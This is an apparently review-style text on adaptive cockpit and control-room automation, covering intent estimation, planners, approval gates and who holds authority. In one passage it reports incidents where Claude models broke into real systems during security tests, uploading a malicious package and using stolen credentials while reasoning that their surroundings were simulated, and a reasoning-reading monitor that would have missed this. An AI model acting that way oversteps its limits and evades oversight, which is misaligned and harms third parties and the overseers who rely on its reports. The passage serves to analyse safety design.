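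**The intent estimator** covers events that the sensors cannot detect, such as small-arms fire. If the pilot manoeuvres evasively, swings a weapon round and makes certain radio calls, the estimator can match this pattern to a stored template and activate "Actions on Contact". It also compares the crew's actions with the mission plan and revises the task network if the crew seems to have adopted a different goal.

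The system next **allocates tasks**, considering only the divisions of work that the pilots have authorised for each upcoming task. For the report on the threat, they might allow three: the copilot writes it, the software writes it and the copilot approves it, or the software sends it without the copilot's approval. The pilots can also mark one option as strongly preferred.

The system **allocates displays** according to the tasks. Each division of work has a ranked list of the information the pilots will need, and the system assigns this information to screens, symbols and sounds, starting with the most important. Each pilot has three screens, which will usually show a sensor page, a tactical map and a flight page when the threat appears. The system removes the navigation symbols from the map, shows the threat's range and zooms in. When the crew decides to attack, a weapons page may replace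 the copilot's flight page. If a pop-up window would cover an enemy position, the system moves the window.

The system settles conflicts between these aims by scoring the cockpit configuration as a whole. The score combines a tally of unmet information needs, departures from what pilots expect, and disturbances to the display with an estimate of the crew's workload. If there is time, the system tries other configurations, and when time runs out it uses the best one it has found.

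Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system assigns a penalty of 6 points to leaving the flight page up, because the copilot cannot see the weapons, and 2 points to the disturbance of changing the page. The system would change the page, but if the penalty for the missing information were only 1 point, it would leave the screen alone. A system can therefore recalculate whenever the active tasks change and still, as Miller reports, only occasionally alter what the crew sees.

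The most original part, and one of the simplest, was a set of four small buttons with text displays at the top right of each pilot's instrument panel. They showed the inferred mission context, the pilot's most important task, the copilot's, and the associate's own. If an entry was wrong, the pilot could press its button and select another. Earlier associates gave pilots no such direct way to see and correct an inferred intention. A pilot who planned to slip past a threat could tell the system to stop preparing for a fight, instead of reversing each display change separately.

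### Working out what the crew is doing

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate matched actions to templates. A probabilistic version of the same inference shows more clearly how it can go wrong.

Suppose most alarms during a start-up are expected, so the pump crew leaves the procedure to deal with a fault after only one alarm in ten. A system that treats the pump trip like any other alarm therefore starts with a probability of 0.1 that the crew has turned to the fault. The operator then mutes an alarm and opens the feedwater page. Operators do this 80% of the time when they have turned to a fault, but also 10% of the time when they are continuing step 74, since heating the boiler involves checking the feedwater.

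Write *F* for "the crew has turned to the fault" and *A* for the observed actions. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*F* | *A*) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47.

The crew is eight times as likely to take these actions if it has turned to the fault, but the system should consider it slightly more likely that the crew has not. Out of 1,000 such alarms, the crew turns to a fault after 100 and takes these actions in 80 of those cases. It also takes them in 90 of the other 900. A system that changed the display every time it detected these actions would be wrong in 90 cases out of 170.

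More evidence helps if it is new. If the operator then phones a technician, and that call is also eight times as likely during a fault whichever page is open, the probability rises from 0.47 to about 0.88. Zooming in on the pumps adds much less, because operators who open the feedwater page often do so even without a fault. If they zoom in 90% of the time during a fault and 80% of the time otherwise, the probability rises only to 0.50. An estimator that treated the zoom as independent evidence could reach 0.88 from what is nearly a single observation.

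The state of the plant can matter more than any single action by the operator. A system that accounts for pump A having stopped might start from a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the same two actions would then raise it to 0.89. This is a good reason to combine the intent estimator with a context model. Whether the system should act on 0.89 or ask the operator first depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

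Assigning probabilities to explanations does not help if the true one is missing from the list. If the operator opened the feedwater page because a colleague asked for a pressure reading, an estimator whose only options are "fault" and "step 74" will still divide all the probability between those two. The Pilot's Associate partly addressed this problem with an error monitor, which received the actions that its intent estimator could not explain. The monitor might catch a slip, but the software might not be able to distinguish sensible improvisation from a mistake. Intent estimation is therefore weakest in unscripted situations, which are much of the reason for having an intelligent agent.

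### What the helicopter tests found

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews flew the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in Boeing's full-mission simulator. Each pilot first had about 14 hours of classroom teaching and 11 hours of simulator training. The crews then flew short test scenarios, followed by four realistic missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with the associate's software and two without it. All four missions had the same advanced sensors and automation, which made the baseline better than in many experiments on adaptive automation.

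Pilots rated their workload at 57 out of 100 without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. They also felt less time pressure (62 without it, 46 with it) and less need for effort (63 and 49). Their ratings of their own performance on the same questionnaire did not change significantly. But on a separate questionnaire, with a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their effectiveness at four kinds of mission task more than half a point higher with the associate. Miller suggests that pilots may have judged their performance against what they thought they should achieve with the equipment they had.

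According to the pilots, the intent estimator "frequently" activated "Actions on Contact" when it should. It also did so between "seldom" and "now and then" when they meant to continue past the threat. They corrected the display changes about as often. They still found the system predictable and the four-button display of considerable use. All eight left every display function on during the full missions, although they could have switched any off. Miller thinks the predictability and the buttons may have made the mistakes easier to tolerate. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group without the buttons.

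The results cover much less than the full design. The team had implemented intent estimation only for "Actions on Contact" and had not implemented task allocation, for lack of time and money. The lower workload therefore came from the planners, the combined sensor picture and the automatic display changes, with some help from recognising one task, and is not evidence that software can divide work well between two pilots and itself. The crews also knew when they were using the associate, and Miller's paper appeared before the team had finished analysing objective measures of performance.

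Flight tests followed in a modified Apache at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Boeing (1999) announced that the prototype had logged more than 90 flight hours but would need further tests before the Army could field it. Norris reported in *US Army pushes cockpit management technology* that the team wanted to prove the system's reliability and show that crews could accept, reject, modify or override its recommendations. Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the prototype had flown more than 91 sorties in two months, and described the Army's plans to install the system in upgraded Apaches. These accounts include no measurements of the associate's effect on crews. The flights showed that the software could run in a real helicopter, whereas the full-mission demonstrations of the Pilot's Associate had been simulations.

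### Agents that commit to a plan

A task network works well when a trained crew leads and the software follows, but an agent that acts for itself also needs a way to decide on a course of action. In the belief-desire-intention model, which Bratman, Israel and Pollack described in 1988, an agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are outcomes it favours, and its intentions are plans it has committed to. The model represents the agent's own intentions and does not by itself provide a way to infer the operator's.

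After the pump trip, such an agent might believe that the shared water line is clear, desire to protect the boiler and save the start-up, and form the intention to bring pump B into service. Once committed, it considers only how to carry out that intention instead of comparing it with every alternative. This saves time when the crew has eight minutes, and it makes the agent easier to follow. But an agent that holds to its plan too firmly will continue after the facts have changed, and one that reconsiders too readily may produce a new plan with each noisy reading. A designer therefore has to specify which beliefs should end the commitment, such as the belief that pressure has fallen at pump B's inlet, which suggests a blockage in the shared line.

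Many belief-desire-intention agents choose from a library of plans that people wrote beforehand. They can switch plans sensibly as their beliefs change but, like a script, they have no specific response to a pump trip during start-up if nobody wrote one.

A planner fills such gaps by building the plan itself. Pinto, in *An Open and Modular Architecture for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, sets out a typical design, in which one module estimates the current state, another stores knowledge and a third makes decisions. The planner computes

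*π* = plan(*S*, *G*, *O*, *E*),

where *S* is the current state, *G* the goal, *O* the actions available, *E* the model of the surroundings, and *π* the resulting plan. The description of each action includes its preconditions, its possible effects, and costs such as time or fuel.

This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planner built for the late-1960s mobile robot Shakey. STRIPS worked backwards from the goal, and Brachman and colleagues report that its typical plan for Shakey had six steps. In the power plant, a planner of this kind would start from the goal of a steady water level. That goal requires a flow of water, which starting pump B would produce. Starting pump B requires an open isolation valve, normal inlet pressure and enough time before the burners shut down. If time is short, the planner searches for an action that gains time, such as turning down the burners.

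In Pinto's design, the software that carries out the plan should check each action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterwards, and both checks are necessary. Suppose again that a technician has closed pump B's isolation valve without recording it. The precondition check passes because the valve is still recorded as open, but the effect check fails because pump B starts and no water flows. The crew has lost perhaps half a minute, but the failed check shows that the system's model is wrong.

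A plan validator also runs the model forward to check whether the rest of the plan can still work. If the water level will reach its limit before pump B can deliver enough water, the validator returns that future state as the reason the plan fails. The system can then repair the plan, make a new one or request a different goal. Pinto notes that planning algorithms do not usually report why they could find no plan. This omission is serious for an operator because "no plan found" might mean that the start-up can no longer succeed or only that one valve reading is out of date.

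Pinto also suggests that when one agent asks another to act, the request should include the state that the first agent has assumed, so the second can refuse if its own information differs. A planner could do the same for people by displaying "assumes pump B isolation valve open" beside its recommendation. The operator who had sent the technician might then spot the mistake. Pinto illustrates the architecture with a vehicle crossing a city but reports no experiment, so the case for its value to human operators rests on reasoning alone.

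### A simulated operator and an approval gate

Planners model the plant in detail but often leave out the person operating it. A simulated operator, built with a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R or Soar, can fill this gap. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines such a simulation with language models in a system for nuclear control rooms.

NuHF-Claw first uses a neural network to identify the event from plant data. A procedure graph then links each written step to the screens and buttons the operator must use, including their coordinates. In the team's example, one sequence of valve checks takes 11 consecutive interactions. The graph also limits the language model to operations that exist on the interface.

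Next, a language model writes ACT-R code for a simulated operator, who works through the same steps. This gives an estimate of how long a real operator would need. Because people vary, the system treats the time as a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow performances, with a spread of *σ* = 0.28. If the time available is *t* and the median time needed is *m*, the probability of running out of time is

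*P*<sub>t</sub> = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the pump crew has eight minutes for work that typically takes six, *P*<sub>t</sub> is about 15%. If searching through alarms adds a minute, it is about 32%. A forecast like this could show that a small delay matters before the crew has fallen behind.

A second language-model component estimates the probability of a mistake in thinking, *P*<sub>c</sub>, from conditions such as the complexity of the situation. It uses a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for analysing human error and takes up to 150 seconds. For the pump crew, that would be almost a third of the time available. Xiao and colleagues recognise the delay as a problem and propose smaller, local models.

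Finally, a gate combines both probabilities. If the risk is low, the system can help the operator find the right screen. If the risk is high, the system can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for approval. As with other help that arrives when the operator is overloaded, the operator may not check these suggestions carefully.

This veto is also weakened by its reliance on a language model, which produces the *P*<sub>c</sub> estimate and writes code on which the *P*<sub>t</sub> estimate depends. If the model misunderstands the situation, it may make a bad recommendation and also underestimate its risk. Although the gate is a separate component, its evidence is therefore not independent of the recommendation it checks. In runtime assurance, by contrast, a simpler, verified monitor can block the complex system.

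Xiao and colleagues tested NuHF-Claw by having graduate students carry out reactor shutdown procedures on a full-scale simulator. They report three students in one place and six in another. Each student spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task, so the total of about three hours fits six students better. The researchers compared the predicted times with logs of the students' cursor movements, and the predicted workload with questionnaires. They report close agreement on both, but give no figure for the error in the predicted times.

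The experiment did not compare operators with and without NuHF-Claw's help, and the paper reports no case in which the gate stopped a bad recommendation. The abstract nevertheless lists constraining unsafe recommendations as a demonstrated ability. The students also marked each step on a paper card before and after doing it. This eliminated missed steps, so the test could not show whether the system would catch them. Trials with working control-room crews have yet to take place. There is some evidence that the simulated operator resembles a student following a known procedure, but none that the whole system makes a control room safer.

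Professional pilots have tested some current cockpit assistants. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a study in autumn 2025 in which 21 commercial pilots flew three simulated phases of flight with and without an assistant. During taxiing and take-off, the assistant followed the pilots' radio conversations to help with instructions from air traffic control. Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force Tests AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload* reports that 24 military test pilots flew in a Learjet with a Stanford assistant that finds the right emergency procedure within seconds. Both sources describe the results as still under analysis.

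### What language models add, and how they misread context

Encoding knowledge by hand takes a lot of work. For the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, designers had to record each task's information needs, the displays that could meet them, and the pilots' preferences. Cognitive models normally require specialists to write code for each task, but in NuHF-Claw a language model writes it, which could make it practical to cover many more procedures.

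Language models can also use unstructured context. Suppose the technician who closed pump B's isolation valve left a note in the shift log saying "B shut for gasket, back after lunch." A planner that reads only the valve database will still treat the pump as available. A language model could connect the note to the planned recovery and warn the crew. It could likewise use a telephone report that the strainer is hard to reach.

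This flexibility also allows the model to choose an action that doesn't suit the situation. A procedure graph can prevent the model from making up a button that doesn't exist, but it cannot ensure that pressing a real one is appropriate. The model also has to interpret the context correctly and revise its interpretation when new evidence contradicts it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test involved breaking into a target to retrieve a secret. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

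In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task history, so the model was able to interpret the evidence. Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

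The model's incorrect belief was only part of the problem. When Anthropic reran the episode from intermediate points with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network, the model wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise and that attacking it was permitted.

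These incidents happened under conditions unlike those in a control room. The models carried out attacks for 10 hours or more, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and people had given them false information about their surroundings. A feedwater aid would have far fewer actions available. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, taking severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But people in industrial plants often give false information, as with the closed isolation valve. An assistant whose instructions describe pump B as available might attribute the missing flow to a slow sensor, especially if it would otherwise have to abandon its plan.

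The assessment also reports that one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably in tests. For the pump crew, a checker should therefore look at the assistant's proposed action and fresh plant readings before it sees the explanation. It could also use a separate copy of the model that has not spent the past hour working on the same plan.

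Operators face a similar difficulty when they read the explanation themselves. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated, largely because the models' reasoning described them that way. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. The four buttons in the helicopter avoided this weakness because they displayed entries from the same task network that controlled the screens, so correcting an entry changed what the system did. A language model can write "current task: restore feedwater" without that sentence determining what it does next. To give operators the same kind of control, designers would have to store the inferred task outside the model and make the displays and planner depend on that entry.

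## Who decides when the system changes its behaviour

The four buttons in the helicopter let pilots correct the associate after it had changed their displays. Its designers could instead have made it ask before each change, or wait for a pilot to request one. All three designs could use the same task network and planners, but they differ in how much say the pilot has and when.

### Assignment, authority and responsibility

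Feigh and colleagues distinguish assignment, authority and responsibility. Assignment determines who carries out a task. Authority is the power to change how the task is done, including who does it. Responsibility means answering for the outcome. During the start-up, an automatic controller keeps the boiler's water level steady. The crew has the authority to switch the controller to manual and is responsible for the result if the burners shut down.

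Giving a task to a machine usually changes who performs it, but the operator is still responsible for it. The operator therefore has to monitor the machine and coordinate with it, which is new work. Levels of automation don't show this responsibility well. Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale specifies that the operator must approve starting pump B, but not who is responsible if the pump runs dry.

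Someone can also be responsible for an outcome without having the authority to affect it, which Woods called a double bind in 1996. Suppose the adaptive system takes over the feedwater valve after the trip and locks the manual control until pump B is running, so that nobody disturbs the changeover. The operator notices that no water is flowing but cannot intervene. If the burners then shut down, the operator will have to explain a failure that he or she could not prevent.

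### From asking to acting

There are four main ways to start a change. The table applies them to turning down the burners after pump A trips.

| Arrangement | What happens | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator asks | The operator tells the system to turn the burners down | The burners stay up |
| The system proposes | The system offers to do it and waits for approval | The burners stay up |
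| The system acts unless stopped | The system announces that it will do it in ten seconds | The burners go down |
| The system acts and reports | The system does it and displays a message | The burners are already down |

Under management by permission, the system acts only with the operator's consent, as in the first two rows. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects, as in the third row. In the fourth row, the operator can only reverse what the system has done.

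The last column matters most in an emergency, because an overloaded operator may well do nothing. The crew then gets no help under management by permission, while a mistaken action by the system goes ahead under management by exception.

A single system can offer several arrangements. According to Inagaki, the Aegis defence system on warships has a manual mode, a mode that automates the weapon process but leaves the fire button to the operator, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave no time for a human response. But Feigh and colleagues warn that changing the style of interaction can disrupt operators' understanding of the automation. A crew used to the system waiting for approval may not realise that the system will act when a countdown ends.

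People also differ in which arrangement they prefer. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force simulation in which participants could choose how much automation to use for analysing images from uncrewed aircraft. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the level at which the system acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones tended to choose a level that required their consent.

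### Briefing the machine like a colleague

Miller and Parasuraman argued in 2007 that operators should start changes in the system's behaviour. As Feigh and colleagues summarise their view, operators should delegate to automation much as a supervisor delegates to a junior colleague. The supervisor chooses which tasks to hand over, how the colleague should do them, and how much to monitor and approve. Most tasks consist of smaller ones, so the operator can delegate some parts and keep others.

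At the start of the shift, the pump crew might tell the system, "If a feed pump trips, turn the burners down to half and group the alarms, but don't start the other pump without asking." The crew members would then know what to expect, and they would have made the decision while they had time to think.

The Air Force team built a version of this for uncrewed aircraft, in which a spoken command could start a "play", a planned series of automated tasks. The operator could also take direct control of an aircraft and later hand it back. Ruff and Calhoun report promising ratings and comments from nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft who tried a demonstration or saw storyboards. In a separate small experiment, people used the stick and throttle to draw an aircraft's future path on a map, typically in less than a minute. The team estimated that this would take 90% less of the operator's attention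 than flying the path by hand. These results suggest that delegation can be quick, but they are not evidence that it makes missions safer.

Rouse objects that asking for help takes attention when the operator has the least to spare. Inagaki quotes his argument that someone with the resources to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Feigh and colleagues cite a finding that people do not plan ahead when they are very busy, so the pump crew may not think to delegate anything in the first minute after the trip.

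Delegating in advance largely avoids this problem, but only for situations the crew foresees. The instruction given at the start of the shift is in effect a short script written by the operator instead of the designer. This helps because the operator knows about that day's maintenance work and will be present when the script runs. However, the script won't cover a blockage in the line that feeds both pumps unless someone anticipated it.

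### Experiments on who starts the change

In the experiments described earlier, Bailey and colleagues also compared the students who pressed a key to automate the tracking task with those whose brain signals switched it. Both groups did the same set of tasks.

| Measure | Brain signals | Key press |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 58.6 | 73.5 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 33.6 |
| Fuel management error | 159.8 | 182.8 |
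| Automation failures detected | 87% | 89% |
| Instrument readings recalled correctly | 68% | 64% |

Only the difference in workload was statistically significant. It probably came from having to ask, since the students who got the key-pressers' schedule without asking gave ratings close to the brain-signal group's. But the two main groups came from separate experiments with 18 students each. The key-pressers also had to ask again every ten seconds to keep the help going. An operator who could delegate the tracking for the next five minutes might find asking much less of a burden.

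Ruff and Calhoun describe a better-controlled comparison, in which the same people used both kinds of system. In some trials, the automation for analysing images changed with the participant's performance. In others, participants could change it themselves at any time. When participants were in control, they were better at noticing changes on another display but took longer to analyse the images, though both differences were small. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level of automation kept people alert but added to their work, which would explain both results.

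Operators may also choose badly, so their preferences are an uncertain guide to what will help. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), participants watched and listened for targets. Those given a preassigned level of automation performed better than those who chose among four levels during the task. People who were better at controlling their attention tended to choose less automation.

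Older experiments that Inagaki reviews suggest when each arrangement works best. In 1991, Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to automate a tracking task. A 1993 experiment by Hilburn and others found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation. But Harris and others found that operator-started automation could be less beneficial when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. They also found that tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. A pump trip late in a long shift combines a sudden change in workload with fatigue, so it is a poor time to rely on the crew to start the automation.

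In a review for the US Army, Vogl and colleagues tried to draw practical guidance from newer aviation research on static, adaptable and adaptive ways of activating automation. Their searches returned 2,555 records, nearly half of them duplicates. Screening left 133 articles, mostly reviews, design specifications or discussions of what an adaptive system might do. Only 13 applied adaptive automation in aviation.

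Vogl and colleagues condensed 40 specific recommendations into ten general ones. They advise that a system should adjust the division of tasks to the pilot's mental state, but also let pilots intervene by hand and tailor its behaviour to their preferences. This combines adaptive and adaptable control, which seems sensible given the mixed experimental results. However, the 13 applications were too varied to compare directly, and Vogl and colleagues relied on their own judgement to condense the recommendations. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers advise than of which activation method works best.

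### When the machine should act first

A widely held principle of human-centred automation is that the operator should always have final authority. Inagaki argues that this is usually reasonable but sometimes wrong, because people sometimes have too little time to decide well.

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should reject the take-off. From V1 onwards, the pilot should continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin braking. If the alert comes 3 knots below V1 and the aircraft is gaining 4 knots a second, it will pass V1 if the pilot hesitates for one second.

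Inagaki modelled this decision mathematically, allowing for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation, and the consequences of wrong or late decisions. In the model, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, since there is time to judge whether the alert is real. The computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the best choice depends on the circumstances.

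In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray in 1999, shifting authority between the person and the computer led to more accurate decisions than better displays alone. Inagaki still thinks better displays would help. An "Engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. Inagaki says a display reading "Go" or "Abort" would help, and that the pilot could not keep authority throughout without such a change.

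A ground-collision system for combat aircraft uses a similar arrangement. It first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does not respond aggressively enough, it takes control to avoid the ground. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot approve a manoeuvre, so management by permission would be useless here.

Sometimes a machine can act without waiting for the operator, to complete what the operator is clearly trying to do. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a ground warning and applied maximum thrust to climb. They did not retract the speed brakes, panels they had extended earlier for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the accident, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at once. Because the two commands conflict, the software would need to infer very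 little about the pilot's intentions.

The case against letting the machine decide is that computers fail too. If a faulty sensor can start an action without approval, as one did with MCAS, operators may have to watch the system constantly, which adds to their work. Inagaki's model allows for false alerts, but its conclusions depend on accurate estimates of how often these occur.

The pump crew has minutes to act, so Inagaki's argument mostly does not apply at first, but it begins to apply as time runs out. A system could propose turning the burners down as soon as pump A trips, then turn them down automatically when two minutes remain if the crew has not responded. Running out of time is a weaker reason to let the system start pump B without the crew's approval, since the pump's isolation valve may be closed.

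### Acting, asking or waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a general rule for choosing between acting, asking and waiting, which is to take the option with the highest expected value. Horvitz developed the rule at Microsoft Research for LookOut, a program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could then open the calendar or draft an appointment.

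For the pump crew, the change might be switching the display from step 74 to a page for dealing with the fault. Count leaving the display alone as zero. Suppose that a correct change is worth 4 and a wrong one costs 6, because it hides something the crew is using. If *p* is the probability that the crew wants the change, the expected value of acting is

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6.

Changing the display without asking has a positive expected value only when *p*, the probability that the crew has turned to the fault, is above 0.6. After the operator muted an alarm and opened the feedwater page, the intent estimator put *p* at 0.47. The expected value would then be −1.3, so the system should not change the display without asking.

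Whether it should ask depends on what the question costs. Suppose that answering takes attention worth *c*, and that the operator answers correctly. The system gets the benefit of 4 if the crew wants the change and avoids the loss of 6 if it does not, so asking is worth

4*p* − *c*.

If asking the question carries a penalty of 1, asking is worth 0.88 at a probability of 0.47, more than acting or waiting. The system should wait below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and about 0.83, and act alone above that. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.6 to about 0.83.

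The table compares a question that carries a penalty of 1 with one that carries a penalty of 3. The penalty might be higher because the operator is on the telephone and trying to start a pump.

| Probability that the crew wants the change | Value of acting | Value of asking at cost 1 | Value of asking at cost 3 | Best choice at cost 1 | Best choice at cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | −1.30 | 0.88 | −1.12 | Ask | Wait |
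| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.80 | −0.20 | Ask | Act |
| 0.89 | 2.90 | 2.56 | 0.56 | Act | Act |

With these values, asking is never the best choice if its penalty is more than 2.4. The limit is *BL* / (*B* + *L*), where *B* is the benefit and *L* is the loss. This expresses Rouse's objection numerically. When the operator is busy enough, the system should stop asking and either act or wait.

But a busy operator may also lose more from a wrong change. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If the harm from a wrong display change is 12 instead of 6, the system should act only when the probability is above 0.75, so at 0.70 it should wait. The user's hurry can also lower the threshold, because going without wanted help then does more harm. A designer therefore cannot assume that high workload always justifies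 more automatic action.

The system may be able to make a question less disruptive by choosing a better moment to ask it. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer emails before LookOut offered help, so the program learned to delay its offers. In the control room, the system could wait for the telephone call to end. Feigh and colleagues cite a model that predicted with 78% accuracy how interruptible people said they were. It would need testing on operators in an emergency.

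LookOut also treated silence as a refusal, so if the user did not answer, it apologised and disappeared. It waited longer before doing so when it rated the user as more likely to want help. This is a good default for a calendar, where missing an offer means a few extra clicks, but it could be fatal in a ground-collision system.

The rule does not specify who should choose the values. LookOut let users set either the values or the thresholds directly. In a power plant, letting each operator do so could make the system behave differently after every shift change. The plant's engineers might instead fix a range for each type of action and let the crew adjust the thresholds within it.

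### Does an override put the operator in charge?

An override gives the operator real control over automatic action only if the operator has enough time to use it, enough information to know when to use it, and enough practice to use it correctly. Designers often defend automatic action by saying that the operator can override it, and regulators may also want a person to have the final authority.

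Suppose the system announces that it will start pump B in 10 seconds unless the operator stops it. The operator, who is on the telephone, takes 4 seconds to notice the message, 15 to check the isolation valve and inlet pressure, and 2 to press the button. This takes 21 seconds in total, so the operator can cancel the start in time only by skipping the check. A 30-second countdown would give the operator time to check before deciding, and would use only a sixteenth of the eight minutes available. A ground-collision system cannot wait that long. If the pilot has no realistic chance to stop a mistaken manoeuvre, holding the pilot responsible for it creates the double bind that Woods described, even though the cockpit has an override.

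The operator may also miss the announcement. One of the 13 applications that Vogl and colleagues reviewed used brain signals to predict when pilots in real flight would miss an auditory alarm because they were overloaded. A countdown that relies on a tone is therefore least dependable when the operator is overloaded.

Even an operator who has time to act needs to know what the system is doing and how to stop it. In 1994, an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot unintentionally selected the autopilot's go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot had the authority to land. According to Inagaki, the pilot also knew that the mode was on, but pushed the controls to descend instead of following the correct procedure to cancel it. Pushing the controls was the natural way to override the autopilot, but the autopilot treated this as a disturbance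 and countered it more strongly, so the pilot pushed harder still.

Explaining the system's reasoning may not be enough either. In another study that Vogl and colleagues summarise, pilots trusted an automated flight planner more when it gave them more insight into its reasoning, and felt less need to verify its recommendations. That saves time when the planner is right, but makes pilots less likely to catch a plausible mistake. But checking also takes time. In one of the Air Force simulations, Ruff and Calhoun found that people took longer to plan routes with high automation because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid.

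Operators also need experience of the system being wrong. Vogl and colleagues review a simulated lunar landing in which people detected failures more accurately when failures were more frequent, whatever the level of automation. They recommend training with frequent failures and periodic returns to manual control. Trainers could make the pump crew's simulator propose starting a pump whose isolation valve is closed, and record how often the crew stops it in time. The result would indicate how much control the override gives the crew in practice.

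Approval becomes harder when one person supervises many machines. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which language-model agents turn an operator's spoken or written command into tasks for a team of drones. One agent interprets the command, another finds places on a map, and a third selects drones and plans their movements. The operator must preview and confirm those movements before the drones carry them out. The researchers have demonstrated the prototype with real drones, but they give no measurements of how well operators catch mistakes in the previews.

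An operator could soon have more approvals than one person can handle. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 15 seconds to check, six drones take up 45 seconds of every minute. Twelve would take 90 seconds, so the operator would have to let the drones wait or approve movements without checking them. Merritt and colleagues also warn that strong alerts can make the operator focus on one problem and neglect the wider mission, and that it can become unclear who approved what.

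Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, identify the same limits across many kinds of agents. Repeatedly asking people for approval burdens them, and passing a decision to a person does little good if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. The researchers suggest letting users constrain an agent's choices without specifying every action. They also want agents to account for delays in the person's response and for actions already under way.

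In the drone team's case, the operator could approve a search area, a minimum battery level and a list of places to avoid, and the drones would choose their own routes within those limits. They would request approval before leaving the area or flying near people. This is delegation in Miller and Parasuraman's sense, and it leaves the operator with fewer decisions and more time for each. It also makes responsibility easier to trace if the system records the limits the operator set, what information they had at each approval, and how long they had to respond.

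## How altered displays, schedules and procedures affect safety

A change can stay within the limits an operator has set and still do harm. Suppose the pump crew has allowed the system to rearrange the displays without asking. After the trip, the system opens a page on changing pumps and makes room for it by closing the shift log, which contains the technician's note that pump B's isolation valve is shut.

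### Who, when, how and what

Feigh and colleagues sort adaptations into four kinds, which change who does a task, when it happens, how the operator and the system exchange information, or what information the operator sees. The table gives an example of each after pump A trips.

| Change | Example | Benefit sought | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does a task | The system takes over the water level | The operator can concentrate on the pumps | The operator takes the task back without knowing what has happened to it |
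| When it happens | The system postpones routine checks | Fewer interruptions | A postponed check turns out to be urgent |
| How they interact | The system reads alarms aloud | The operator can look elsewhere | The speech drowns out a telephone call |
| What information appears | The system hides the burner readings | The feedwater readings are easier to find | The crew misses a burner fault |

One system may combine several kinds of adaptation, as does the Communications Scheduler, an aid for soldiers described by Feigh and colleagues. When it detects a high workload, it sorts incoming messages, changes their order, and makes the soldier ask for them instead of delivering them at once. This prevents interruptions, but a soldier who isn't expecting a message has little reason to ask for one. If the system rates an urgent message as routine, the message may wait until the workload falls.

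Changing who does a task can leave people with a harder mix of work. Feigh and colleagues describe another system that classifies routine targets automatically and changes mode when it has difficulty identifying one, which lets the operator concentrate on the difficult cases. Human judgement is most valuable in those cases, but the operator no longer keeps it in practice by handling the easy ones.

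A system that reschedules tasks must rank them by urgency and importance, and both can change suddenly. The system postpones the hourly check of pump B's lubricating oil, along with other routine checks, because it would be a nuisance in the first minute after the trip. But pump B is about to take the whole load, so the check now matters more than at any other time in the shift.

Changes to interaction include a new layout, a switch from text to speech, and a different rule about who has to ask for information. Feigh and colleagues think designers have probably avoided changing such rules during operation, because operators expect consistent behaviour.

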